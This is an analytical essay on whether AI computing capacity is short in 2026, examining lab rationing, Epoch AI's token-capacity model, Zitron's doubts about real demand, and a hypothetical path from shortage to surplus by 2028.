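The clearest signs of a shortage come from the spring of 2026. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at peak hours, and OpenAI began closing its video generator Sora while use of its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reported that Amazon blamed "capacity constraints" for limiting its growth, and that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said her company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute.

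It is unclear how far the limits have loosened since. OpenAI plans to double the price of its fastest service in March 2027, which suggests it expects fast computing to stay scarce. But that service is for customers in a hurry, so its price is weak evidence about ordinary use.

Microsoft's latest results are consistent with either customers or capacity limiting growth. Azure's revenue grew 48% in the September quarter, so Microsoft clearly wasn't short of customers. But *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company's capital spending was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Late deliveries or caution about demand could explain the difference. The headline of Insider Monkey's *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT) Delivers Strong Azure Growth as AI Demand Exceeds Supply* supports the first explanation, but the article is about an investment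 fund's letter, which is much weaker evidence than a statement from Microsoft.

Construction delays, such as those at OpenAI's Abilene campus, are easier to see. They prolong a shortage and postpone the revenue that the builders and labs are counting on.

Open-weight developers can run short of compute too, as Moonshot did when it stopped taking new Kimi subscribers in July 2026. Taboga concludes that a service running a near-frontier model can grow with demand only if the model's developer also has enough chips. Customers who left a closed lab for Kimi K3 would still have been competing for compute. However, Moonshot is Chinese and had not yet published K3's weights, so its pause may reflect China's limited access to chips and the lack of other companies hosting K3 more than a worldwide shortage.

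### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) is the most detailed attempt to compare demand with capacity. It estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold.

To estimate capacity, Epoch imagined running one open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

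A model answers a request in two stages. It first reads all the input at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. It then writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again. One fetch can serve many users, so a busy rack of chips produces tokens much more efficiently than a quiet one.

Suppose B users share a rack of 72 GB200s, and each sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Moving data takes 869 milliseconds however many users there are, plus half a millisecond for each. The chips can do both jobs at the same time, so the total is whichever takes longer:

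time in milliseconds = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B)

With 100 users, the rack takes 919 milliseconds to write 100,000 tokens, or about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users, it writes about 667,000 a second. Adding more users beyond that doesn't increase output and makes everyone wait longer.

Real racks are slower. Epoch adjusted its model to match 111 test runs and allowed for a common technique in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them. This gave about 400,000 tokens a second per GB200 rack. Multiplying by the number of racks, and allowing for the faster GB300s, gives a world total of roughly 20 billion tokens a second. The total falls to 6 billion if users send 25,000 tokens per request, which is typical for coding agents, and to 500 million if they send 128,000.

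Epoch bases its range for demand on software engineers' token use. Meta's employees each used the equivalent of about 1 million output tokens a day, and some Apple engineers could spend $300 a day, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi. If all of the roughly 14 million engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

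Demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9-fold a year. The table shows how long demand would take to catch up with capacity.

| Tokens sent per request | Capacity per second | If demand starts at 200 million | If demand starts at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
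| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.8 years | Already short |

Epoch's numbers are consistent with either a severe shortage in May 2026 or no shortage until 2030. Its conclusion that a shortage is near depends mainly on agents that handle long inputs.

The long-input estimate is probably too pessimistic. Epoch treats each request as new, but agents reread most of their input from a cache, which saves a lot of computation. But the labs' best models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6 and would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

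Epoch also assumes that all of these chips serve customers, and leaves out the other 60% of the world's computing power. These two simplifications roughly cancel out. Capacity would be about 1.7 times Epoch's figure if two thirds of all AI compute served customers, as Deloitte forecast for 2026, and about 0.7 times if only 27% did, as at Anthropic.

The tenfold growth rate is a bigger problem because it comes from tokens that Google and other companies processed, and nobody can process more tokens than their chips can produce. If use grew tenfold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth must have come from smaller models, more efficient software or chips that had been idle. Epoch acknowledges that its comparison leaves out efficiency gains and that price changes affected demand. If those gains continue, use could keep growing tenfold a year without any shortage.

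Events since May have only partly supported Epoch's prediction that a compute crunch would make tokens from large models more expensive. Chip rents rose, but the labs cut the prices of their best models. 中财网 also reports that some trackers now show token use growing more slowly.

### Is the demand real?

Zitron thinks the apparent shortage hides a lack of real customers. He estimates that the $1 trillion of chips Nvidia expects to sell through 2027 would need $435 billion of revenue a year to pay off. Analysts' forecasts he collected in August put the AI revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft at only about $304 billion in their 2027 financial years, including $197 billion from labs' spending on compute.

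The comparison overstates the gap, because Nvidia also sells to Oracle, the neoclouds and Meta, which earns its money from advertising. But the argument is still serious, because about two thirds of the forecast revenue depends on a few labs, and Zitron thinks other customers' spending is inflated too.

One reason he gives, in Where's Your Ed At's *AI's Economics Don't Make Sense*, is that subscriptions are subsidised. He argues that customers on monthly plans use more compute than they pay for, and that "every single service is losing money". Some plans were certainly generous. One from Anthropic let Telnyx run its agents for far less than the normal price.

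That discount doesn't show how much money Anthropic lost, because its normal prices are far above the cost of serving customers. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, so subsidies can't explain most of its sales. Subsidies may matter more at OpenAI, which earns about half its revenue from consumers and hasn't published the cost of serving them.

Ending the subsidies would probably reduce token use without making demand collapse. If subscribers had to pay twice as much per token, an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.9 implies they would use about 19–46% fewer tokens, and the labs' revenue from them would rise.

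Zitron also objects that the cloud providers' biggest AI customers are labs that spend investors' money, some of it from the cloud providers themselves. This does make the providers' revenue less secure, but when Anthropic rents chips to answer AT&T's requests, the demand comes from AT&T. Treating all of the labs' spending as artificial leaves out most of the industry's real customers.

Zitron's objection is much stronger for research. Most of Anthropic's compute spending is a bet on future models. Anthropic's revenue covers its whole compute bill, so its customers are in effect paying for that bet, while investors still pay for much of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* partly answers Zitron, because the two labs used only a small part of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share is growing.

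Zitron attributes much of AI spending to peer pressure and faith in unproven productivity gains. The huge bills of early 2026 support his view, and many companies have since introduced spending caps. But if most of the demand had been waste, the labs' sales should have fallen once companies started checking their bills. Instead, Anthropic's revenue and OpenAI's sales to businesses both grew quickly in the third quarter. This is good evidence that customers value what they buy, though it doesn't prove that it makes them more productive. There is no good evidence on what share of corporate AI use pays for itself.

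### How a shortage becomes a surplus

Compute can be scarce now and too plentiful in 2028, because companies have to order it long before they use it. Zitron says a data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build. A company that starts building one in response to the high rents of December 2026 will open it between mid-2028 and the end of 2029. Chips for a building already under construction can arrive within about a year.

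A lot of capacity is already on its way. In June, JPMorgan estimated that chipmakers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025, according to Parekh. 中财网 reports that Nvidia has offered up to $118 billion of guarantees to support its cloud customers. These guarantees could keep orders high for a while even if rents fell.

In the hypothetical timeline below, capacity grows by about 70% a year because companies placed their orders during the shortage. Customers' needs grow quickly in 2027 and more slowly after that.

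| Units of compute | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 170 | 290 |
| Needed to serve customers | 70 | 115 | 150 |
| Needed for research | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| **Shortage or surplus** | **20 short** | **20 short** | **50 spare** |
| Research needs, if they double every year | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| **Shortage or surplus in that case** | **20 short** | **45 short** | **60 short** |

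Throughout 2027, every builder can cite high rents and turned-away customers as proof that the world needs more data centres. A year later, 17% of the capacity is idle, although customers' needs have more than doubled since 2026. Capacity can sit idle even while demand is growing, if demand grows more slowly than builders expected.

Research could prevent the surplus, because labs can nearly always find more experiments to run, and AI systems that do research themselves would need still more compute. 中财网 reports that optimists expect AI self-improvement to make compute use grow faster and push compute rents higher.

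However, labs fund that research from revenue or from investors, and both would be harder to get if customers were leaving for cheaper models. Research is therefore more likely to absorb surplus compute when the surplus comes from building too much than when it comes from customers leaving.

Lower rents would help put idle chips to use. If rents fell by a third in 2028, the research budget that would have bought 90 units would buy 135, using up nearly all the spare capacity. But chip owners would earn a third less on each chip they rented out at the new price, and those who had borrowed against 2026 rents might be unable to repay their loans even with every chip in use.
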